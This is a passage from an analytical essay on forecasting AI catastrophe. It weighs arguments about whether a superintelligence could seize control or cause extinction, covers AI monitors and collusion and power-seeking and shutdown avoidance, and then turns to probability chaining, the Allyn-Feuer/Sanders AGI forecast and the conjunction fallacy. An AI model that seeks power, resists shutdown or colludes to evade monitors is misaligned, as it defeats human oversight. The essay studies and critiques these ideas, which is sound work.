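But this is an advantage at thinking, and titotal asked about a contest for control of the world. Go players start level and never have to wait for an experiment. Humans would start with the factories, the armies and the power stations, as if Stockfish had to play without its queen. The AI might still win, but forecasters could not take that for granted. Physics also limits what it could do. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* argues that the constraints on energy are so well understood that any energy technology a superintelligence built would probably be one humans had at least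 considered.

Kraus objects that "intelligence is not the same as power". Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to use simulations and existing data to get around slow experiments, and Kraus accepts that this could speed up research enormously. Inventing microscopic factories that copy themselves might still be hard, especially for an AI that is only moderately superhuman. An AI in a weak position could also wait until its position improved. Waiting makes an initial advantage less important, but it gives people more time to notice.

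### Whether there are many ways to win

Which missing steps must be filled in depends on what counts as the AI winning. The most demanding version is killing everyone, which researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, have studied. In *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Vermeer (2025) describes how he worked with an engineer and a mathematician to test the hypothesis that no one can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone through nuclear war, disease or climate change, not whether it would try.

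They concluded that nuclear war probably wouldn't kill everyone, because there are too many people, too widely scattered, even for the world's 12,000 or so warheads. Disease was harder to rule out. One that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could eventually revive the species. But the team thought a deliberate attack might kill nearly everyone it reached, so the main obstacle would be reaching communities that had cut themselves off. They also thought someone could deliberately make the planet too hot for humans, though ordinary carbon emissions wouldn't do it.

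Vermeer thinks an AI could cause such an extinction only if it had the goal of doing so and could gain control of the necessary physical systems, persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing, and keep itself running after society collapsed. Vermeer also finds it plausible that someone will build an AI with this goal and all three abilities, perhaps unintentionally.

A sceptical team looked for a mechanism and found two, both of which face formidable obstacles. This partly answers Kaveh, but it leaves open how an AI would acquire the four capabilities, especially control of physical systems and independence from human labour.

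The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns on these dangers, replied in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*. One of its two objections was that the team had no reason to assume that a superintelligence would limit itself to three methods. This is the chess argument again, and a commenter on the reply asked for an example of a fourth method. Without one, a reader can reasonably assign some probability to unknown methods but has little basis for making it high.

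The other objection, that an AI could take control without first killing everyone, is better. Conquerors rarely kill everyone in a country. The Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered in 1940 after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, roughly 0.01% of the population. An AI that took control in a similar way could cause extinction later, by any means and at any speed. If its control really was permanent, the method of killing would be a detail that can be left out.

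This changes the order of the steps, and the first one now needs the most justification. Rotterdam shows that a surrender can take few deaths, but not that it can take little force, because the bombing came in the middle of an invasion by one of the strongest armies in the world. An AI would need a substitute for that army. The Observatory suggests that it could spread propaganda, steal money and hire people. Those are real ways to gain influence, but nobody has shown that together they would give an AI control of governments that are trying to resist.

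### Whether people can leave the game

At any point, people can restrict what an AI can access, switch it off, pass laws or decide not to build the next one. They can also use other AI systems against it. Kraus notes that there could be billions of highly competent AI agents by the time a superintelligence appears, and suggests that cheap models could read another system's outputs and messages for signs of malice. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that people wouldn't know how to keep those systems on their side either, and that the AIs might cooperate with one another and leave humans out.

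Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, gives a reason to doubt this in *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026). He thinks current models show "bounded misalignment", meaning that their failures are related to the task they were given. A model might follow a request literally and miss its point, or break common-sense rules to finish the task, but it doesn't pretend to do the task while secretly working towards an unrelated goal. If he is right, a model told to monitor another model won't collude with it, so adding more monitors will catch more failures, which it wouldn't if all the monitors were secretly working together.

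Barak doesn't define bounded misalignment precisely or claim that it will last. He also accepts that a model good enough at scheming might escape detection, so he wants developers to look for scheming throughout training, before a model becomes good at hiding it.

The Sable story assumes that people barely use any of these options. When the story begins, Sable has just finished training and can solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famously hard math problem. Its makers run no real safety tests, no meaningful AI regulation exists anywhere, and no one suspects that an AI caused the plague. Kraus considers these assumptions unrealistic today and even less realistic in a future with AI as capable as Sable. Some AI regulation and safety testing already exist, though neither has yet been tried against a superintelligence.

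Leaving the game also gets harder with time. A company can easily switch off a system it is still testing, but a country that runs its hospitals, banks and power grid on AI would do itself serious harm by switching it off. People could gradually let the third condition come true.

### Whether the AI is playing to win

Stockfish plays to win because its programmers gave it that aim. In *AI could defeat all of us combined*, Holden Karnofsky assumes that AI systems coordinate to overthrow humanity and asks what would happen next. The chess argument needs the same assumption, because superior skill makes a player more likely to reach its goal, but we can't infer the goal from the skill.

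The usual way to fill this gap is to say that power helps with almost any goal. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, finds three claims here that people tend to run together:

1. Some things, such as power, would improve an agent's chances of achieving a wide range of goals.
2. A wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
3. They would pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently and catastrophically lose power.

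Most arguments support the first claim, but a takeover requires the third to be true. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Few people want to rule the world, and that is only partly because they would be unlikely to succeed.

Misalignment alone doesn't supply the missing step, because an AI that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned but harmless. To be dangerous in the way the argument requires, an AI would have to care far too little about human disempowerment, or care about something else so much that nothing could outweigh it. Thorstad accepts that training often produces the wrong goals. In one experiment, an agent that had learned to open chests with keys began collecting keys and ignoring the chests. But that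 agent was very simple, and he doubts that a system with a broad understanding of human affairs would go wrong so badly. He told GPT-4o, which he calls far from the best model, that its only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, then asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up its research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

That exchange is weak evidence. It shows that the model can identify what people would object to. Yudkowsky and Soares worry about the aims a far more capable system would act on, and a polite answer to a hypothetical question doesn't reveal those.

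Thorstad's criticism of the mathematical arguments is stronger. In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues proved that, for most ways of assigning rewards to outcomes, an agent does best by keeping its options open. In a simplified case, an agent can either shut down, which leads to one state, or stay on and choose among three other states. If the four rewards are shuffled at random, the highest lands on the shutdown state one time in four, so the agent prefers to stay on in three-quarters of the shuffles.

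In reply, Thorstad replaces the single shutdown state with ten harmless ones. In each, the agent never comes back and counts sheep in a different way. The same shuffling now favours the harmless states ten times out of thirteen. Either people can make AI safe by offering it lots of ways to count sheep, or a sensible agent would treat all ten states as roughly the same, in which case counting states is little help in predicting what it will do.

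He also objects to the shuffling itself. Someone who values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100 would become a robber if the two numbers were swapped, but that doesn't mean this person is lucky not to be one. The person's values came from an upbringing that was never equally likely to produce the reverse. Developers don't assign an AI's values at random either.

Bensinger's 2023 essay contains a reply of sorts. He thinks most of the possible plans for achieving a superhumanly ambitious goal, such as building a fast computer emulation of a human brain, would kill everyone if carried out, because most would include grabbing resources and removing threats. On this view, the danger comes from the task and doesn't depend on the AI having any particular goal. But the argument requires AI systems to produce plans that are more like random draws from this set than like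 human plans. Bensinger believes that current methods lead in that direction. Thorstad's objection to shuffling applies here too.

They disagree mainly about how well training will narrow the aims of a system much more capable than today's. If Barak is right about current models, training already narrows their aims a good deal. Nobody has shown that this will continue, or that it will fail badly enough to produce Thorstad's third claim. The case for catastrophe and the case for safety can both be missing a mechanism.

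### Attempts to describe the middle

Several researchers have tried to fill in the missing steps. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* starts from the hazard and works back to its possible causes. Sienicki and Sienicki work forwards, asking at each stage what could carry the harm further and what barrier could stop it. They distinguish three possible outcomes. In extinction, no humans remain. In irreversible collapse, people survive but permanently lose the capacity to rebuild a viable civilisation. In permanent disempowerment, people may be numerous and prosperous, but they have lost any real influence over the future and any realistic way to regain it.

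These endings can come about by different routes. One begins with harm that spreads, defeats attempts to intervene, becomes a catastrophe on the scale of civilisation and then defeats attempts to recover. The other has no disaster in it. People hand over important decisions because AI makes them better or more cheaply, their own ability to challenge those decisions weakens, and eventually they have no way back. The total probability is therefore a sum:

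P(permanent ending) = P(catastrophe) × (1 − Q) + P(permanent ending without a catastrophe)

Here Q is the chance of avoiding all three endings if a catastrophe happens. Sienicki and Sienicki give no numbers, so the ones here are invented. If the chance of a catastrophe is 10% and Q is 95%, the first part comes to 0.5%. If the quieter route adds 2%, the total is 2.5%. Proving that humanity would recover from any catastrophe would remove only a fifth of that total.

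Evidence that a society would collapse doesn't show that the collapse would be permanent. A society that hasn't recovered after a century may still recover later, so anyone who argues that a collapse would be irreversible has to explain why nobody could ever rebuild.

Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, tried to draw a pathway from hazard to harm for each of six risks. For sudden loss of control, Chin found that the usual arguments don't describe the physical path, and had to borrow one from a work of fiction in which a superintelligent AI makes weapons and drones. According to Chin, people who worry about this risk concentrate on preventing or aligning superintelligence, so they see less need to say what happens if both efforts fail. Chin compares this risk to the 1973 coup in Chile, which ended 46 years of democratic rule. The coup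 shows that control can disappear quickly, but the plotters already commanded the armed forces.

The steps to gradual loss of control were easier to lay out. AI becomes good at many jobs, employers use it widely, and people lose their incomes and, with them, their independence. Each step resembles something economists already study. The steps also affect what people would do about the risk. In the sudden case, most precautions have to come before anyone builds the system. In the gradual case, people want AI that is good at many tasks, so most precautions have to come later, in how society adopts it and who shares in the benefits.

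Barak describes a wider range of bad outcomes in less detail: catastrophic misuse, misalignment, a few people seizing power, authoritarian countries gaining the upper hand, and a "hot mess" in which many smaller failures combine. He finds Sable less realistic than AI 2027, a scenario in which a series of AI systems gradually becomes more capable and less trustworthy. If things go badly, he guesses the outcome will be a hot mess. In his example, job losses turn the public against AI, a terrorist attack leads the American government to restrict new models, the United States and China develop their models in secret, and one side strikes first while it thinks it has a temporary lead.

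He says that nobody can predict exactly how a hot mess would end in disaster. This large gap does little harm to his argument, because he claims only that if things go badly, a hot mess is the most likely way. He expects things to go well. Anyone who claimed that a hot mess is probable would have to explain why the smaller failures would add up to a catastrophe instead of staying separate or prompting people to fix them.

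Barak also argues that the path matters in practice, because restricting powerful models to governments and a few trusted companies might prevent misuse but could help a small group seize power. A government may therefore need to fill in a gap before it acts, even if a forecaster can leave it open.

### When a gap may stay open

These questions can help a reader decide whether an author has to fill a gap:

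1. What exactly has to happen between the step before the gap and the step after it?
2. Can anyone describe at least one way for it to happen that fits what people know about the world?
3. If someone blocked that way, would others remain?
4. Is someone or something trying to make it happen, and is it much better at this task than whoever is trying to prevent it?
5. Could the other side end the contest or change its terms in time?

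A gap is a missing detail and may stay open if the answers to the second, third and fourth questions are yes and the answer to the fifth is no. The fourth and fifth questions don't apply when nobody opposes the step, as with the pump, where any competent plumber will do. If a gap fails this test, the author should fill it or give the step a credence that reflects the doubt.

An argument clearly doesn't need to specify how a capable AI with internet access would get money, because people earn, borrow and steal money online every day, and stopping one method would leave plenty of others. It probably also doesn't need to specify how an AI with permanent control over humanity would kill everyone if it wanted to.

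The step where it gains that control doesn't pass the test yet. Yudkowsky and Soares have described one way it could happen, and a superintelligence might well find others, but people could still change the conditions it faces, and no one has shown how large an advantage it would need to overcome their head start. Someone who expects a very large advantage and a slow human response could reasonably give this step a high credence, but the AI being smarter isn't enough to justify one near 100%. The step about motive fails more clearly, because being better at reaching goals doesn't give an AI a goal of the right kind.

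The same test applies to hopes for safety. The prediction that "researchers will work out how to align superintelligence" leaves a gap that many talented people are trying to close by several methods. But no one has shown that any of these methods would work on a system smarter than its makers, and the system itself might work against them. Bensinger concedes that humans sometimes succeed when many things have to go right at once, as in NASA's rocket launches. NASA, however, had working rockets to study and could learn from the ones that blew up.

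## Multiplying the probabilities: how many steps a confident conclusion can bear

Once an author has written out every step that matters and given each one a credence, they can combine those credences into a single probability for the conclusion. The arithmetic is short, but people often put the wrong numbers into it or misread the answer.

### The chain rule

For three claims, the rule is

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

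In a longer argument, we multiply by the probability of each new claim, assuming all the earlier ones are true. This is the chain rule, and counting shows why it always holds. Suppose the traveller with the bus, trains, flight and ferry keeps a record of 1,000 journeys. The bus ran on time on 900 of them. On 855 of those 900 she also caught the first train, and on 684 of those 855 she caught the second train too. The rule multiplies 900/1,000 by 855/900 by 684/855. The 900s and 855s cancel, leaving 684/1,000, the share of journeys on which all three legs went right. The rule holds whatever made the trains late, even if the delays had a common cause.

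So the fact that someone multiplied probabilities is never a good objection in itself. But a critic may well be right that one of the numbers is wrong, or that the conclusion doesn't depend on exactly these steps.

The steps can go in any order. If the traveller started from the ferry and worked backwards, the separate probabilities would change, but their product would stay the same. People usually follow the order of events because those conditional probabilities are the easiest to judge.

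Multiplying overall probabilities instead of conditional ones is an easy mistake, and it assumes that the steps are independent. On that assumption, the traveller's five legs, at 90% each, gave her a 59% chance of arriving on time. But if snow causes every delay and always stops all five legs at once, she arrives on time on 90% of days. If no two delays ever fall on the same day, each leg spoils a different tenth of her days, and she arrives on time on only half of them. Each leg has the same overall probability in all three cases, so she can't work out her chance of arriving on time from those figures alone.

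### How many steps a target allows

If every step has the same conditional probability p, the product of n steps is pⁿ. To find how many steps keep the product at or above a target T, take natural logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition:

pⁿ ≥ T

n × ln p ≥ ln T

n ≤ ln T / ln p

The inequality reverses in the last line because ln p is negative. The largest allowable number of steps is ln T / ln p, rounded down. For a target of 50% and steps that are each 90% likely, that is 0.693 / 0.105, or about 6.6, so the argument can have at most six steps. Six steps give a product of 53%, and a seventh lowers it to 48%.

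| Credence in each step | Steps that keep the product at 10% or more | At 50% or more | At 90% or more | At 95% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 90% | 21 | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| 95% | 44 | 13 | 2 | 1 |
| 99% | 229 | 68 | 10 | 5 |

How long an argument can be depends on what it is for. Someone can use 21 steps, each 90% likely, to show that a disaster has a 10% chance, which is plenty to justify some precautions, but can use only one such step to show that the disaster is 90% likely.

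For the product of n equally probable steps to reach T, each step needs a probability of T^(1/n). With ten steps, each needs about 99% for a product of 90%. Carlsmith's argument has six steps, which need about 89% each to reach 50% and about 99.1% each to reach 95%, the low end of Alexander's guess at MIRI's credence. Few people can honestly say whether they are 97% or 99% sure that, for example, a government will fail to respond to a warning, but over ten steps the product is 74% at 97% each and 90% at 99% each.

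The steps in a real argument are seldom equally probable, and one weak step sharply reduces how many others the argument can include. If one step has a probability of 60%, the argument can include only three more at 95% before a fourth takes the product below one half. The product can never exceed the probability of the weakest step, so a reader testing a confident conclusion should start with that step.

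### What uncertain premises guarantee

The chain rule needs conditional probabilities, which people often don't have. They may have judged each premise separately to be 95% likely, without asking how the truth of one affects the probability of another. They can still work out something about the conclusion's probability by using a theorem that the philosopher Ernest Adams made the basis of a logic of uncertain reasoning.

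The theorem is about valid arguments, in which the conclusion cannot be false if all the premises are true. Define the uncertainty of a claim as the probability that it is false. Then

uncertainty of the conclusion ≤ sum of the uncertainties of the premises

If six premises are each 95% likely, their uncertainties of 5% add up to 30%, so the conclusion is at least 70% likely. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013), Patrick Suppes first established this way of bounding a conclusion's probability in 1966.

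The proof has two steps. If the conclusion of a valid argument is false, at least one premise must be false, so the probability that the conclusion is false can't exceed the probability that at least one premise is false. That probability, in turn, can't exceed the sum of each premise's probability of being false, because the sum double-counts cases in which several premises are false.

If the six premises were independent, the probability that all of them are true would be about 74%. In the worst case, no two of them ever fail together, and the probability falls to 70%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that this worst case is possible whenever the premises are consistent and the argument needs every one of them. Without knowing how the premises are related, we cannot guarantee a probability above 70%.

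Adding premises lowers the probability they guarantee for the conclusion and widens the range it could fall in. With one leg at 90%, the traveller knows her chances exactly. With two such legs, her chances lie between 80% and 90%, with five between 50% and 90%, and with ten between 0% and 90%. *Degradation in Probability Logic* examines how additional premises widen the range of possible probabilities for the conclusion in several standard forms of argument. Ten premises at 90% each therefore guarantee no probability above zero. The premises alone then give no reason to believe the conclusion, though that isn't evidence that it is false.

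In a lottery, premises that are each almost certain can validly lead to a conclusion that is certainly false. If there are 1,000 tickets and one will win, each ticket is 99.9% likely to lose. From the premises "ticket 1 will lose", "ticket 2 will lose" and so on, it follows that no ticket will win. Each premise has only a 0.1% chance of being false, but over 1,000 premises those chances add up to 100%. As Adams and Levine pointed out in 1975, it takes many premises this likely to produce such an unlikely conclusion. Multiplying 99.9% by itself 1,000 times would give a 37% chance that no ticket wins, when the true chance is zero. The chain rule gives zero, because once the other 999 tickets have lost, the last one has no chance of losing.

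Reassuring arguments about AI can have the same structure. A company that is 99.9% sure that each of 1,000 deployments will be safe should be much less sure that all of them will be, unless it has reason to think they would fail together or not at all.

The theorem also gives a needlessly low guarantee if an author lists premises that the conclusion doesn't need. Suppose the man who wants a swimming pool is 90% sure of getting the permit, 80% sure that he can dig the hole himself, 80% sure that a hired digger can, and 60% sure that his brother will lend him a wheelbarrow. The uncertainties add up to 90%, which guarantees only a 10% chance that he gets a permit and a hole. But he doesn't need the wheelbarrow, and leaving it out raises the guarantee to 50%. He also needs only one of the two diggers. A refined version of the theorem gives half weight to each of two premises when either one is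 enough, so the total uncertainty falls to 10 + 10 + 10, or 30%, and the guarantee rises to 70%.

### When the product is only a floor

The traveller's five legs connect 59% of the time, but she may arrive more often than that, since a friend might drive her when a train is late. In general,

P(conclusion) = P(every step is true) + P(the conclusion comes about although some step is false)

The last term can't be negative. So if the steps are enough to bring about the conclusion, the product of their probabilities is a lower bound on the conclusion's probability. The two are equal only when the conclusion can't come about any other way. That is why Carlsmith treated his 5% as a lower bound.

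To treat the product as a ceiling, one needs a different assumption, that the conclusion can't come about unless every step is true. People slip from one reading to the other without noticing. A sceptic who multiplies out a defender's story, gets 2% and announces that disaster is 2% likely has assumed that this story is the only way for disaster to happen. The defender may have offered it merely as one way. (How to add up several routes is a separate problem.)

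A defender of the argument can also overestimate the probability of its conclusion if the listed steps are necessary but not sufficient. The true probability is then lower than the product of the steps' probabilities, because something the list leaves out could still go differently. For example, showing that an AI would gain control of a country's power grid does not show that it would gain control of the country.

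### A forecast built from ten steps

The best-known attempt to answer a question about AI by multiplying probabilities is *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), which Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders wrote for an Open Philanthropy contest. They multiplied ten conditional probabilities and got 0.4%. Their forecast is about when transformative AGI will exist and doesn't address whether it would be dangerous.

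They define transformative AGI, roughly, as AI that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less, with $25 an hour as the test. This demanding definition excludes AI that outperforms people at everything but costs too much to run, as well as cheap AI that excels at some jobs but fails at others. Sanders has said that they would have given higher probabilities for a looser target, such as AI that is as smart as humans or that more than doubles the world's output.

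In the table, the steps and credences are theirs, and the last two columns are worked out from them.

| | By 2043 | Credence, if all earlier steps succeed | Running product | Total if this step were certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Someone invents the algorithms for transformative AGI | 60% | 60% | 0.67% |
| 2 | Someone invents a way for AGI to learn faster than humans | 40% | 24% | 1.0% |
| 3 | Running it costs less than $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% | 3.8% | 2.5% |
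| 4 | Companies make cheap, good robots in large numbers | 60% | 2.3% | 0.67% |
| 5 | Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% | 1.1% | 0.87% |
| 6 | Regulation doesn't derail it | 70% | 0.74% | 0.57% |
| 7 | Delays caused by AI itself don't derail it | 90% | 0.67% | 0.44% |
| 8 | Wars don't derail it | 70% | 0.47% | 0.57% |
| 9 | Pandemics don't derail it | 90% | 0.42% | 0.44% |
| 10 | Severe depressions don't derail it | 95% | 0.40% | 0.42% |

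Sanders explained several of the numbers in the discussion under *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely*, the online post that introduced the paper. He thought twenty years was not long for developing the algorithms, since easier problems were taking longer and AI scientists had often been overconfident. He called forecasts above 60% "completely reasonable" but struggled to justify anything near 100%.

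The 40% probability of fast learning rests on a contrast between games and the physical world. The program AlphaZero could learn quickly because a computer can simulate a board game perfectly and determine immediately who has won. Companies that train self-driving cars have imperfect simulations, so they send out fleets to drive millions of miles and pay people to supervise and label the results. Sanders struggled to imagine how an AI would become the world's best swimming instructor by practising on huge numbers of children. The estimate also reflects limited time, since an AGI that arrived in 2038 would have only about four years to learn nearly every human job.

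The lowest number, 16%, depends on how much computing it takes to do what a brain does. The paper estimates that software and hardware together have to become at least 100,000 times more efficient. On robots, Sanders pointed out that employers rarely hire people to operate them by remote control, even though plenty of people would do it for a dollar an hour and already have general intelligence. This suggests that the robot bodies of the time weren't good enough for most jobs, regardless of what controlled them.

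The 0.4% forecast is so low mostly because of five middling or low probabilities about technology. The last five steps together have a 38% chance of success, so deleting all of them would raise the forecast only to 1.1%. A list of ten steps doesn't have to come out near zero. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also put the probability by 2100 at 41%, which ten equal steps would give at about 91% each, compared with 0.4% at about 58% each.

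### Whether the steps are independent and necessary

Most critics of multiplying many probabilities together make one of two objections. The first is that the steps depend on each other. AI that can do research would help engineers design better robots and chips, so success at the early steps should make the later ones easier.

Sanders replied in the forum discussion that the ten figures already allow for this. They are conditional on the earlier steps, and he and Allyn-Feuer would have given some of the later ones far lower probabilities otherwise. As a defence of the method this is entirely correct. It doesn't show that they raised the later figures enough. Sanders suggested to his main critic, a commenter named Paul, that their biggest disagreement was over how quickly AI would speed up its own development, and Paul agreed. If it does so very quickly, the later probabilities will look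 "too low and too independent". (People may be prone to errors of exactly this kind.)

The other objection is that transformative AGI doesn't need every step to succeed. Paul called the case "very unnecessarily conjunctive" and compared it to a mistake about averages. Suppose a pupil takes five exams and wins a prize if her total is above average. About half of all pupils will win. She doesn't have to beat the average in every exam, because a strong result in physics can make up for a weak one in French. Someone who thought she did, and who assumed her scores in different subjects were unrelated, would put her chances at one in 32.

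Paul thought several of the ten steps were like exams. Better algorithms can make up for scarce computing power. A very capable AI might do useful physical work with clumsy robots, while a weaker one would need superb robots. If so, transformative AGI could arrive without robots meeting whatever standard the fourth step sets.

Sanders again pointed to the conditional probabilities, but Paul was right that they don't help here. They give the correct chance that all five exam results are above average, but that is still the wrong question. The defence has to be that each step is necessary.

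That defence works for half the list. Sanders explained that the 70% for wars is the chance that no war delays AGI past 2043, not the chance of peace, and he expected that most wars wouldn't delay it that long. If one did, the forecast event would by definition not have happened, so this step can't fail while the event still happens. The steps for regulation, pandemics and depressions work the same way. Paul complained that these steps only correct for bad news and that the list has none for good news. But good news can go into the probabilities of the earlier steps, and Sanders says it did.

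The case for treating the technical steps as necessary is weaker, because how good the robots must be depends on the AI, and how many chips the world needs depends on the algorithms. To make each step necessary, the paper would have to require only robots that are just good enough, given how capable the AI turned out to be. It is hard to assign a probability to a step defined that way. When Sanders invited Paul to fill in the ten probabilities himself, Paul answered that he didn't understand what the events meant well enough to try. He also thought that the condition about cost, taken literally, already came close to implying the conclusion. Shah did not have this difficulty assigning probabilities to Carlsmith's list.

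Sanders also defended the low total by noting that none of the ten figures is extreme and that their product is small because it reflects uncertainty about so many things. He thought Paul was the more confident one, because Paul considered both the algorithms and rapid self-improvement very likely. Sanders has a point, since a person can be unsure about every step and still end up 99.6% sure that an event won't happen. But this reasoning holds only if every step is necessary. If some steps can make up for others, doubt about each one should leave a forecaster much less sure that the event won't happen.

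There is also little track record to show whether the method works. Sanders had done well in SciCast, a forecasting tournament on science and technology, but he advised against giving that result much weight. Most of its questions, such as whether Amazon would offer drone delivery by a certain date, had answers within months or years.

### The forecast in late 2026

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders published their numbers in June 2023, a few months after the release of GPT-4. AI has advanced a great deal since then, so a reader today should not use them without reconsidering them.

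Progress in AI bears most directly on the first three steps. Someone who now considers all three certain and changes nothing else gets a total of about 10%. But the other seven probabilities should change too, because they depend on how the early steps succeeded. Sanders made this point about wars and pandemics. He and Allyn-Feuer expected transformative AGI, if it came by 2043 at all, to come near the end of the period, when even a short delay would push it past 2043. If it looks likely to come early, there is time to recover from a disruption. If, for illustration, the same person also raises the probabilities for robots and chips to 80% each, since capable AI would help with both, and those for the five disruptions to 95% each, the total is about 50%.

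However, only about sixteen of the original twenty years remain, so any step on which there has been little progress deserves a lower probability than it did in 2023. This matters most for robots, chip factories and power stations, which take time to build even when everyone knows how.

These changes are large enough that readers today can learn very little from the 0.4% figure about the date of transformative AGI. The separate steps are more useful because readers can check each one against evidence. They can look at how long an AI takes to learn a physical job from real practice, what an hour of its work costs, and whether employers have started to buy robots that a remote worker could operate at a profit.

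Even if the 0.4% were still right, the risk Carlsmith describes could be higher, because his APS systems don't have to be able to do nearly all valuable work. They could be unable to teach swimming, for example. Sanders wouldn't have offered the number as reassurance, since in the same exchange he called AI safety important and neglected, and said that creating things that could be more powerful than humanity was scary.

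## Errors that make a detailed story seem too likely

People often find a prediction more convincing when it comes with a story about how it will happen. A neighbour who hears that a man will have a swimming pool by August may not believe it. If she hears that his cousin will sell him a cheap pump in June *and* that he will have a pool by August, she may start to. But the second prediction is wrong whenever the first is, and it is also wrong if he gets his pump from somebody else. (If he has already bought the pump, that is evidence, and she should become more confident. A guess about what he will buy in June isn't evidence.)

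### Linda and the invasion of Poland

Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, used the term "conjunction fallacy" for the mistake of judging a combination of claims more likely than one of the claims alone. In their best-known experiment, 142 students read about Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, cared deeply about discrimination and social justice, and went on anti-nuclear demonstrations. The students then chose whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller, or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. 85% chose the second option, which cannot be more probable because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

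Tversky and Kahneman think people answer by judging how well each statement fits Linda's description. When the researchers left out the description and said only that she was a 31-year-old woman, almost everyone got the order right.

A plausible cause, like a good fit, can make a story about the future seem too likely. In July 1982, Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would suspend relations. The geometric means of the estimates were 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together.

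Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people find it more natural to ask how likely an effect would be *if* its cause occurred than how likely both are. Suppose an invasion has a 1% chance of happening and would lead to a suspension of diplomatic relations 30% of the time. The chance of both is 0.3%, but the 30% comes to mind more easily and raises people's estimate of the chance of both.

Adding a motive can also make an event seem more likely. Tversky and Kahneman described a secretive importer under police investigation and asked students to rank several possible conclusions of the investigation by probability. When one of these was that he had killed an employee, 23% of students ranked it above his being a drug addict. When that statement also included the motive "to prevent him from talking to the police", 50% did. The added motive rules out revenge and self-defence, so it can only lower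 the probability. Stories about AI takeover usually include a motive too, and readers should expect it to make those stories seem more likely to them.

### Whether the wording explains the result

The psychologists Gerd Gigerenzer and Ralph Hertwig have argued that many people who get the Linda problem "wrong" are sensibly answering a different question. "Probable" can also mean plausible or supported by evidence. People also usually assume that whatever they are told is relevant, so they may take "Linda is a bank teller" to mean that she is *not* a feminist, since the other option says that she is.

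Tversky and Kahneman had already tried several versions of the problem to rule out explanations like these.

| Version of the Linda problem | People | Share who made the error |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the more probable statement | 142 | 85% |
| Rate each statement from 1 to 9 | 119 | 82% |
| Rate them, with the first reading "a bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement" | 75 | 57% |
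| Choose which statement to bet on to win $10 | 60 | 56% |
| Rate each statement, for graduate students who had taken several statistics courses | 64 | 36% |

The wording of the question clearly matters. When other researchers asked how many of 100 people like Linda would be bank tellers, and how many would be feminist bank tellers, the share of wrong answers fell to about 20%. But wording doesn't fully explain the error, because Tversky and Kahneman also found it in an experiment whose instructions didn't contain the word "probable". Students bet on a die with four green faces and two red ones. They won $25 if their chosen sequence turned up somewhere in 20 rolls. One option was red, green, red, red, red. Another was the same sequence with an extra green at the start, so it could never appear without the shorter one. Among the 125 students who played for real money, 65% chose the longer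 sequence, presumably because it looked more like the rolls of a mostly green die.

Doctors made the same error when judging symptoms. On average, 91% of them ranked an unlikely symptom combined with a typical one as more likely than the unlikely symptom alone. When Tversky and Kahneman asked 62 of the doctors how they had understood the question, 60 said they hadn't assumed the patient would have only the symptom listed.

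Later experiments also found the fallacy in bets for real money and in judgements about how objects move. It is less common among people with greater cognitive ability and among people who can discuss the problem with others. Asking about numbers of people instead of probabilities reduces it in some experiments but not others.

The dispute over wording matters less for the forecasters in Istanbul. As the essay *Conjunction Fallacy* points out, each group saw only one statement, so nobody could have taken "suspension" to mean "suspension without an invasion". A weakness of this design is that no individual forecaster contradicted themselves. The two averages can't both be right, but the experiment doesn't show which was wrong. Perhaps the invasion story made its readers overconfident. Or perhaps the other group hadn't thought of Poland, and 0.14% was too low. A story can also correct an estimate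 by describing a route that people had overlooked.

### Runs of likely events

Another mistake is to underestimate how quickly small doubts add up. Suppose a player has to draw a red ball seven times in a row from a bag of nine red balls and one white one, putting the ball back each time. Each draw has a 90% chance of success, but the chance of drawing red all seven times is only 48%. If the bag instead holds one red ball and nine white ones, and the player needs red only once in seven draws, the chance of winning is 1 − 0.9⁷, or 52%, even though each draw has only a 10% chance of success.

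Tversky and Kahneman, citing Bar-Hillel's 1973 research, warn that people who judge probabilities by imagining scenarios will favour outcomes reached through a series of likely steps, such as the success of a plan, over equally probable outcomes that can happen in many individually unlikely ways, such as the failure of a careful plan. The steps to success are easy to imagine in order, while no single story covers all the ways a plan can fail. This can make a forecaster too confident that an AI's plan to take power would succeed, or that a company's plan to keep its AI under control would.

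A forecaster can also go wrong by treating the most likely outcome of one step as certain when estimating the next. Suppose the man who wants a pool has a 70% chance of getting his permit by June. If he gets it, he has an 80% chance of finishing the pool by the end of August, and if he doesn't, a 20% chance. A neighbour who thinks he'll probably get the permit, and then assumes he will, would put his chance of finishing on time at 80%. The correct figure is 0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 20%, or 62%.

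It is especially easy to treat guesses as facts when writing or reading a long scenario. The author picks one event, and everything after it takes place in a world where that event happened. By the last page, a reader may have accepted twenty guesses as background.

### What the authors of *AI 2027* claimed

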